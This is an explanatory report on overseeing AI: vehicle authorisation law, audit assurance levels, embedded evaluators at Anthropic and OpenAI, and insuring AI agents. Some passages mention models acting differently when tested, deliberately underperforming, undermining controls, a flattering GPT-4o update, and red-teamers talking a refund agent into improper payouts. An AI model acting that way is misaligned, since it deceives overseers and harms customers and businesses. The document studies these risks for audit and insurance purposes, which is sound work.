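### Two companies answerable for one car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for a driverless car between the company that answers for its driving and the company that runs the service.

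The first is the authorised self-driving entity, usually the car's manufacturer or the developer of its software. It must show that the car can drive itself safely and legally without a person watching the road. It must also be of good repute, have enough money and be able to keep the car to that standard while the authorisation lasts. The transport secretary decides whether to authorise the car. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose proposals led to the Act, wanted applicants to submit a safety case and an assessment of how the car would affect different groups of people.

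The second is the licensed operator, which the Act requires for journeys with nobody in the car who could take over. The operator must oversee those journeys and respond when something goes wrong. A private car that drives itself on motorways but can hand control back to its owner doesn't need one.

If a robotaxi runs a red light, the regulator will first look to the self-driving entity, but if it stops in a flood with passengers inside and nobody answers their calls, the regulator will look to the operator. One company may hold both roles, as Waymo probably would if it ran its own service in London. If two companies share them, the regulator has to see how they will work together. Even if both have passed their own checks, the car may ask for remote help too late for a competent operator to provide it.

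The Act makes it a crime for either company to give the regulator false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information it should have provided. This addresses the problem in the Boeing case, where the certifier didn't know what to ask for.

The Act requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and this is the hardest thing to check. The phrase is familiar to lawyers from ordinary driving offences, where a court can compare one piece of driving with what a careful driver would have done. Applying it to a fleet is much harder, because nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers to compare with the fleet's. A company could instead show how its car handles a long list of difficult situations, but someone must choose the situations and decide what a careful driver would do in each.

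The government must turn the standard into a statement of safety principles, and in 2025 it asked for evidence on how to do so. It also announced that small pilots of driverless passenger services could begin from spring 2026, and that the full scheme would follow in the second half of 2027.

### How much can an auditor of frontier models see?

Europe and Britain have no such approval for frontier models, the most advanced general models. The AI Act obliges their makers to test them and reduce serious risks, but doesn't require permission to release them. For now, outside scrutiny depends mostly on what the companies agree to show.

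Testing a finished model just before release can miss a great deal. Apollo Research, a safety research group, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model may do serious harm inside the company long before the public can use it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. And a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. Apollo adds that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem behind the 2026 attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

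Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit can support. Each level requires all the access required by the level below it.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers and written reasoning from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; company documents and interviews with key staff | Skills that are hard to bring out in a test; differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
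| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, training data and logs; safety cases, past incidents, records of decisions and staff from across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of every model; all training data; any process, decision or relevant internal message | Very sophisticated deception, for example by people who have tampered with the monitoring |
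| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, the computer hardware, and sites that auditors inspect at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The largest change comes between the first two levels. At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, check whether the model is deliberately underperforming on them, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can also check whether managers followed the company's rules for releasing a model.

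Levels 3 and 4 are for readers who suspect the company of lying. Auditors would track how the company uses its computing power, since a secret training run needs a lot of it. They would also need authority to examine material the company hadn't offered. Brundage and colleagues suggest that level 4 may be necessary to verify an agreement on AI between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

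The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, its authors thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year, level 3 possibly by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They acknowledge that the costs are very uncertain. Some of them work for organisations that do these assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from a larger market. The limits the paper sets out for each level are still useful because they make it harder for an auditor to oversell a short review.

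### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since September 2026 the two companies have begun letting outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants outsiders to see that material and publish their conclusions.

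Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

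OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have different tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
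- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems fair given that its main audience is OpenAI itself.

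OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that talking to employees helps assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

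| | METR at Anthropic, as announced | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broad, close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and people for each task |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, though for Apollo not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI; Apollo can't use what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

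*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that the company breaks its own safety rules, since readers may want to know that while it is still happening.

METR's access at Anthropic probably comes close to level 2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. Transluce's six weeks of access look more like level 1, although Transluce can also see safety case documents, which belong to level 2.

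Even when an assessor has good access, readers may not see much of the evidence. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than it had announced in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which kinds of evidence were missing.

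The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company couldn't give the committee the full report or the missing information. He accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The MPs are in much the same position as passengers who have to trust an aviation certifier, except that no law defines what METR must check. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

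One reason to trust METR is that it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Reporting without the power to refuse

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place their own examiners inside the largest banks. METR's access is similar, but it lacks the examiners' authority, because they work for a regulator with legal powers and METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes this objection and argues that METR is also too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties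 to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them.

Those ties would matter more if METR also depended on the companies for its income. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. Both still depend on the companies for future access, whereas a certifier with legal powers could demand it.

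METR hasn't always wanted the role that others now give it. The earlier *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had never meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its work in 2026 goes much further, but neither METR nor OpenAI's other assessors can license a model, whereas EASA can refuse to certify an aircraft and Britain's transport secretary can refuse to authorise a car. If OpenAI withholds a record that Transluce considers essential, Transluce can publish the refusal, but OpenAI can still release the model.

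## What must an insurer know before covering the system?

An insurer must be able to estimate the losses a system will cause and spread them over many customers. It can then cover even a faulty system that no certifier would approve, at the right price. Suppose a refund agent will almost certainly make about 20 expensive mistakes a year. The insurer can work out their likely cost and charge the shop somewhat more than that. It would have much more trouble with an agent whose losses might be nothing or enormous, if nobody could say which was more likely. It would also struggle if one fault could make all its customers claim in the same week.

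### Estimating the losses

An insurer estimates the expected loss by multiplying the frequency of claims, their severity and the **exposure**, which is the amount of activity the policy covers. For the refund agent, exposure is the number of conversations in a year, and frequency is the number of claims per conversation.

Accidents can become less frequent but more severe, which is what American underwriters fear with driverless cars. Something similar may be happening with AI agents, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report on how to insure them. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI and maintains a standard for AI agents, so the firm would gain if insurers followed the report's advice. AIUC's analysis suggests that incidents per unit of use of the most advanced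 AI fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. By 2025 AI companies were facing lawsuits over deaths. Trout and colleagues consider the incident data too noisy for strong conclusions.

The shop also knows more about its agent than the insurer does, which causes two problems.

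**Adverse selection** occurs when a price attracts mainly the customers who are likely to cost more than they pay. Suppose half the shops in a market enforce refund limits in the payment system and lose $40,000 a year on average, while the other half only write the limits into the agent's instructions and lose $160,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone at least $100,000. Many careful shops will go without cover at that price. The insurer is then left mostly with shops that cost it $160,000 each, and if it raises the price, it will lose the remaining careful ones.

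**Moral hazard** is the tendency of policyholders to take less care, or more risks, because they are insured. Once an insurer pays for wrong refunds, the shop has less reason to pay an employee to check refunds. A deductible, the part of each loss that the shop still has to pay, restores some of that reason.

### What underwriters ask about an agent

Trout and colleagues list questions an underwriter should ask about an AI agent, in addition to the usual ones about the applicant's revenue, industry and customers. The last column applies their questions to the refund agent.

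| Subject | Questions | Why the answer matters here |
|---|---|---|
| The job | Does the agent deal with customers or only with staff? Does it recommend actions or carry them out? How open-ended is its work? | An agent that only recommends refunds can't pay a fraudster by itself |
| The design | Is there one agent or several? Does it handle text, images, speech or other software? | A second agent that checks claims may repeat the first one's mistakes |
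| The people in charge | Who manages the risk, what do they know about AI, what may they decide, and what is their record? | Somebody must have the authority to switch the agent off on a Sunday |
| Technical controls | What can the agent access? Does anything filter its inputs and outputs or limit how fast it acts? Can staff restore an earlier version? | A cap on refunds per hour limits the loss before anyone notices |
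| Records and plans | What did tests find before launch? What incidents and near misses have there been since? Who does what in an emergency? | Near misses can reveal a weakness before it produces a claim |
| Human oversight | When does a person take over, and how often do people overrule the agent? | An employee who approves everything is a poor safeguard |

They also suggest checking whether the people in charge know basic safety principles such as the "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of the following: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. An attacker usually needs all three to steal data or money. The refund agent breaks the rule because it reads strangers' messages, sees their orders and pays out money. An underwriter who notices this may still cover the agent, but will want to know what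 prevents a customer's message from triggering an improper payment.

Insurers need more than a questionnaire, because applicants often give wrong answers, by mistake or on purpose. Underwriters can also ask for tests. Performance evaluations measure how often the agent fails at realistic work. In red teaming, testers try to make it fail as badly as possible, for example by talking it into a $900 refund. Trout and colleagues would use evaluations to estimate frequency and red teaming to estimate the upper end of severity.

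An insurer can learn the largest possible loss from a limit in the payment system, but not from red teaming. If testers get a $900 refund, the insurer learns that losses can be at least that large, but another attacker might get $5,000.

Insurers normally prefer past claims to tests as evidence of risk, but claims against last year's agents may reveal little about this year's. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. They point to nuclear power, where by the 1970s insurers estimated accident risk very accurately from very little data, probably in part because they employed engineers and inspected the plants. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because customers keep finding new ways to fool AI agents, a problem that reactors don't have.

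Underwriters may also be too easily satisfied. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap between them is only weak evidence that underwriters are too lenient.

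### A premium for the refund agent

Trout and colleagues offer a simple pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × loading for correlated losses) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The probability, or frequency, is the chance of a claim per unit of exposure. The system factor is lower for an agent with good safeguards, and the sector factor is higher for risky industries such as finance. The loading is an extra charge to cover the risk that many policyholders may claim at once.

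Suppose a large shop's agent handles a million conversations a year. One conversation in 50,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $5,000. The insurer treats the shop as ordinary, so it sets the system and sector factors to 1. The insurer uses a loading of 1.3 and a margin of 20%.

1. A million conversations at one claim per 50,000 produce 20 claims.
2. Twenty claims at $5,000 each cost $100,000.
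3. The loading raises this to $130,000.
4. Dividing by 0.8 gives a premium of $162,500.

The formula has no separate entry for the insurer's staff, offices and claims handling, so in this example the $32,500 margin must also pay for those.

The price depends heavily on what the insurer knows:

| What changes | Premium |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $162,500 |
| Strong safeguards earn a 25% discount | $121,875 |
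| A payment limit halves the average claim to $2,500 | $81,250 |
| One conversation in 25,000 leads to a claim | $325,000 |
| One conversation in 1,000 leads to a claim | $8,125,000 |

Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on safety reports.

The last row is the highest claim rate still plausible after the 3,000 clean trial conversations described earlier. Without other evidence, an insurer couldn't rule out that a fair price is 50 times what the shop expects to pay. Showing that the rate is below one in 50,000 would take about 150,000 conversations without a claim, which this shop would handle in eight weeks. An insurer could start with a low payout limit, read the logs for two months, and then offer more cover at a better price.

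Ordinary bad luck is a much smaller problem. If the estimates are right and the claims are unrelated, the shop will usually have between about 15 and 25 claims a year. The premium would pay for 32 claims of $5,000, before the insurer's own costs, and the shop would exceed that number only about once in 200 years. An insurer with 1,000 such shops could predict its average cost per shop to within about 1% in most years.

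### Why a shared model defeats pooling

That calculation assumes that one shop's claims are unrelated to another's. But if 1,000 shops use agents built on the same language model, one bad update to that model could make all of them pay fraudsters on the same day.

Suppose each shop has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs $1 million. The expected annual cost is $10,000 per shop, whether the failures are separate or shared. But the standard deviation of the total cost across all shops, which measures how far that total typically is from its average, is much larger when the failures are shared.

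For one shop, the standard deviation of the loss is √(0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $99,500. If shops fail independently, the standard deviation of an insurer's average loss across *N* shops is this figure divided by √*N*. If the failure is shared, every shop has the same result, so the standard deviation of the average stays at $99,500 however many shops the insurer covers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, in which the variance of the average loss approaches *q*(1 − *q*)*d*² as the number of policies grows. Here *q* is the chance of the common failure and *d* is the extra amount it costs each policyholder.

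| Policies sold | Standard deviation per policy, separate failures | Standard deviation per policy, shared failure | Total cost if the shared failure happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99,500 | $99,500 | $1 million |
| 100 | $9,950 | $99,500 | $100 million |
| 10,000 | $995 | $99,500 | $10 billion |

Selling more policies makes separate failures easier to bear, but it makes the shared failure larger.

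Charging more only partly solves this. In the premium example, the loading brings in $30,000 per shop, three times the expected cost of the shared failure. An insurer with 1,000 shops would collect $30 million a year from it, but the failure would cost $1 billion. The insurer would need 33 years to save enough for one such failure, and there is a 28% chance that one would happen before then. It could charge enough on average and still go bankrupt. To avoid that, it must hold a large capital reserve or pass some of the risk to reinsurers, and both are expensive.

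Choosing customers who use different models helps somewhat. If the shops were split equally among three models, each with its own separate 1% risk, the standard deviation would fall to about $57,400 per policy. To lower it further, the insurer would need customers who use a fourth. They may be hard to find because, according to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on. Three cloud companies also provide about 60% of the computing services that agents run on.

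A developer's deliberate decision can cause failures at many businesses at once. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, and reversed the change a week later when users found that it flattered them and could reinforce their delusions. A similar update might make the refund agent at every shop using the model more willing to believe customers. A developer may also withdraw a model that many businesses depend on.

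A court ruling could produce correlated claims among customers who share no technology. If judges decided that shops must honour whatever their AI agents promise, shops using different models would become liable at the same time. Hinton (2026) calls this kind of event a "legal shock" in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, an account of a September 2026 report by the research organisation RAND. Such a shock can make a practice costly after many companies have already adopted it.

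Shared failures may be less severe than in the example, because many software firms keep a second company's model ready as a backup and model companies can fix faults quickly. Trout and colleagues think the risk is currently low or manageable. Most agents still do narrow jobs and the market is young, so one failure is unlikely to spread far. Insurers also exclude some shared failures and limit what each policy pays. Trout and colleagues expect the risk to grow as businesses depend more on agents and agents interact more with one another. They estimate that fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on failures that arise from those interactions.

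### Pricing by what the agent did

An insurer that charges every user of an agent the same price risks adverse selection, because the same action can be harmless in one business and ruinous in another. Xu and colleagues tested a more precise pricing method that uses the log of what the agent did in each task.

Their software first sorts each logged action into a type, such as reading a file, changing a database or moving money. It then scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain it is, when it happened and how clearly an investigator could link it to a loss. An action that changes nothing scores zero. The software combines the scores with the value of what the customer has at stake to estimate the likely claim. It follows fixed rules, so a customer who disputes a price can see how the insurer reached it.

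In one example, a coding agent fixes a program that misreads dates and then changes a company's live database. Of its ten actions, eight carry no risk. Editing the program raises the estimated chance of failure from 4.7% to 5.9%, and changing the database raises it to 22.6%. The estimate is 22.1% at the end of the task, so with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is about $6,450. Xu and colleagues calculate a premium of $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss, because they add a charge for extreme losses. In practice, an insurer would base its prices on completed tasks and use the current task's log only to stop an action before it did damage.

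In a test on 25,000 computer-generated tasks for four kinds of customer, a single flat price differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for pricing based on logged actions. Under the flat price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000. In a simulated market, the low-risk customers then left and the price rose for everyone else, a pattern known as adverse selection.

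The study also used 1,000 logs from real AI coding agents to measure tail loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. More accurate prices did not reduce tail loss, since charging more for a dangerous task doesn't make the task safer. Pausing an action for review when the expected saving was greater than the cost of the review cut it by 72%, to about $3,100, while intervening in 19% of tasks. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same result but intervened in 51% of tasks. Intervening whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool stopped 26% of tasks and left a tail loss of about $5,000.

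None of these losses came from an insurance claim. Even for the real logs, the researchers used rules to assign the dollar amounts, so the 72% depends on their assumption about how much damage a review prevents. Experts accepted 295 of 300 sampled labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but can't show that the amounts are right.

The fall in pricing error is even weaker evidence. The researchers first chose each synthetic task's hidden chance of failure, then generated the agent's actions from that number with some random variation, so the logs were bound to predict losses well. Real logs predicted losses much less well. On 5,000 of them, the score identified the riskier of two tasks about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

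Xu and colleagues say their results can help compare policies but don't provide final prices. Their method also requires an agent with a defined job and fixed permissions, like the refund agent, because otherwise past logs aren't comparable with future work. An insurer could test the method properly by keeping the logs of several hundred such shops for a few years and comparing its predictions with the claims the insurer paid.

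### What cover can a shop buy?

At the end of 2026 the shop may already have some cover for its agent without knowing it. Many business policies neither grant nor deny cover for AI because they never mention it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. RAND also found that insurers who had taken no position were the largest group. Silent cover may pay when an agent causes a loss, but the shop won't know until it claims, and the insurer hasn't charged for the risk.

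Some insurers are removing this uncertainty by excluding AI. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes model policy wording and has no connection with the ISO that publishes technical standards. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three, all for generative AI in commercial liability policies:

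- One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and completed work.

ISO defines generative AI broadly enough to include the refund agent. If the agent told other shops that an honest customer was a fraudster, she might sue for defamation, and either of the first two exclusions could leave the shop to pay. A general liability policy wouldn't cover a wrong refund even without the exclusions, because it covers harm to others and a wrong refund is the shop's own loss.

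Hinton describes a much broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley, which applies to almost any use of AI, including what a company's executives say about it. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted ISO's optional AI exclusions. Jergler reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them. By November, Lucas (2026) was warning insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most of their clients hadn't checked.

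The shop can also look for a policy that expressly covers AI. Munich Re covers businesses that build or use AI against risks including poor performance, invented answers, bias and privacy breaches. AXA XL offers an add-on to its policies for firms that develop their own AI, and specialists such as Armilla and AIUC sell separate AI policies. These dedicated policies pay at most about $50 million, and Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive, often narrow and in short supply. That limit is plenty for a shop that expects $100,000 of claims a year, but the largest companies would need ten or a hundred times as much.

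The shop should check whether a dedicated policy covers faults in the language model. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model, because these could affect every customer at once. That makes sense for the insurer, but it leaves the shop without cover for one of the dangers it can do least about. Someone must also establish whether the model or the small firm's software caused the loss, which may be impossible without detailed logs.

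### Should insurers exclude AI?

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objects to broad AI exclusions. He said in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, also reports that Doyle's colleague Nick Studer thinks that much AI risk is a new form of an old risk, and that it will be impossible to separate the AI from the other causes of a loss.

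Suppose a customer seeking a refund sends a shop a false photograph, the shop's AI agent recommends paying $260, and an employee approves it without looking. If the shop's fraud insurance has a broad AI exclusion, the insurer could blame the agent and refuse to pay, while the shop could blame the customer or the employee. Marsh sells insurance to businesses and has an interest in policies that cover more, but the example is still awkward for insurers.

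Doyle's point about claims is less reassuring. Claims may be few because AI rarely causes insured losses, or because businesses have only recently given agents the power to act. The public record is little help in deciding which. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI hardly appear. RAND examined the same numbers of generative AI incidents and lawsuits. According to Hinton, 84% of the incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 60% of the lawsuits concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. An underwriter could learn almost nothing from these cases about how often a refund agent pays the wrong person.

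Trout and colleagues defend AI exclusions as a healthy correction, because insurers never priced AI into their older policies, but they want insurers to offer dedicated AI cover instead. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, fears that businesses without cover will hold back from using AI, and wants the American government to help the AI insurance market develop.

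In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and that dedicated AI cover will grow the way cyber insurance grew from small beginnings into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. AI exclusions have spread since they wrote, which weakens the first argument. The second remains plausible for ordinary losses, which insurers can learn to price as claims arrive.

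Insuring AI also depends on businesses being willing to pay. Over 90% of business leaders in one survey said they needed insurance for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But Neil Kessler, chief executive of the broker CRC Specialty, thinks businesses may not buy the cover until there are real losses (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). If only businesses that have already had losses buy it, insurers will face adverse selection from the start.

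### Losses too large for any insurer

Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than the insurance industry can cover. The company's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is tiny compared with such a disaster (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI disasters costing less than about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, such as a terrorist attack with a bioweapon that AI helped design.

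A sudden loss of insurance can stop businesses that a disaster didn't damage, as happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers rushed to exclude terrorism from their policies. Banks had made insurance a condition of many loans, so major building projects stopped, and airlines couldn't fly until the government stepped in. If insurers suddenly excluded AI after a disaster, companies might similarly have to switch off agents that had caused no harm.

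The report discusses four ways to pay for very large losses:

1. **A mutual**, an insurer owned by its customers. The leading AI companies would insure one another, as nuclear power companies do, and would have a reason to inspect one another's safety.
2. **Catastrophe bonds.** Investors receive high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens.
3. **Special liability rules.** A law could make one party responsible for certain disasters without any need to prove negligence, and make the rest of the industry pay what that party can't.
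4. **A government backstop.** The state would pay for losses above a set amount.

Each option has a weakness. A mutual of a few AI companies would spread a loss over very few members, and a flaw in methods they all use could cause them all losses at once. Investors in catastrophe bonds would have to judge a risk that the AI companies understand far better than they do, and these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Liability rules can determine who should pay, but they can't ensure that the liable party has the money. A backstop may encourage carelessness if it is free to companies, and there is some evidence that the American terrorism scheme has had this effect.

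The American system for nuclear accidents combines several of these methods. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government could demand better security or more openness in return for promising to cover the largest losses. The nuclear scheme has so far earned the government slightly more than it cost, but that is weak evidence of what covering AI would cost, since a single disaster could cost more than decades of fees would bring in.

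## Why is trust in each characteristic not trust in the whole?

Suppose the small firm applies for insurance and sends the underwriter seven reports on its refund agent. Each covers one characteristic on a list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. Each report gives 95% confidence that the agent is good enough on that characteristic. The underwriter still can't be 95% confident that the agent as a whole is good enough.

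The list comes from NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk that NIST is now revising. NIST warns that dealing with the characteristics one at a time won't make a system trustworthy.

### How sure can the underwriter be of all seven?

If each report has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right depends on whether they tend to be wrong together.

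| How the errors are related | Chance that all seven reports are right |
|---|---|
| If one report is wrong, they all are | 95% |
| The errors are unrelated | 0.95^7, or about 70% |
| No two reports are ever wrong at once | 1 − (7 × 0.05), or 65% |

The underwriter's joint confidence could therefore be anywhere from 65% to 95%, even though no single report falls below 95%. Confidence in the whole can be much lower than confidence in the weakest part, although NIST writes that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

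The errors will probably partly overlap. If the firm based all seven reports on the same recorded conversations, and those conversations left out fraudsters, several reports could be wrong for the same reason. Overlap raises the chance that all seven are right, but it also means that the agent could be insecure, unfair and inaccurate at once. The expected number of wrong reports is 0.35 in every row of the table, because overlap changes only whether the failures come separately or together, as with insured shops that share a language model.

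As with the seven-part safety case on cyberattacks, 95% confidence in the whole would require 99.3% confidence in each part if the errors are unrelated. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a claim that takes 3,000 trials without a failure to support at 95% confidence would then take about 4,900. The extra trials are manageable for a refund agent but much harder for a driverless car, which has to drive the extra miles.

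### Reports on different systems

The calculation also assumes that all seven reports describe the same agent. A supplier can easily break this assumption without lying, as two of Google's small language models show.

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any single training example can change a model and adds random noise. The strength of its mathematical guarantee depends on a number called ε (epsilon). Apart from a very small allowance for failure, adding or removing one example can make any result of the training at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. VaultGemma's ε is 2, which puts the limit at about 7.4 times. *VaultGemma* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reports that tests detected no memorised training data, but that private models are still less capable than non-private ones.

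*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured one part of that gap. Models wrote encyclopaedia articles, and software split each article into separate claims, which were checked against the real article. On science topics, an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3, a model of the same size that Google trained without differential privacy. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, scored 39.1%. A supplier who quoted VaultGemma's privacy guarantee next to Gemma 3's accuracy would be describing a combination that neither model offers.

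Even two tests of the same model can measure different things under the same name. Researchers often judge privately trained models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model often had better perplexity on a topic than the ordinary version, although the ordinary version got more facts right overall. A buyer who accepted perplexity as evidence of accuracy could choose the less accurate model.

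Tests can differ in their conditions as well as in the version tested. The small firm might test its agent's security in March, its accuracy in June on a newer language model, its fairness only in English, and its privacy with outgoing email switched off. Suppose each of the seven reports covers 80% of the conversations the agent will have. If the gaps are unrelated, only about 21% of conversations are covered by all seven reports. If the gaps fall in different places, there may be no conversation that all seven cover.

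### Privacy at whose expense?

Even if all the evidence concerns the same version, the engineers may have improved one characteristic by making another worse. The best-known example is training that protects the privacy of the data, which can reduce a model's accuracy more for minority groups than for others.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to read handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and compared this now rare digit with 2, which stayed common.

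| Training | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| With differential privacy | 98% | 77% |

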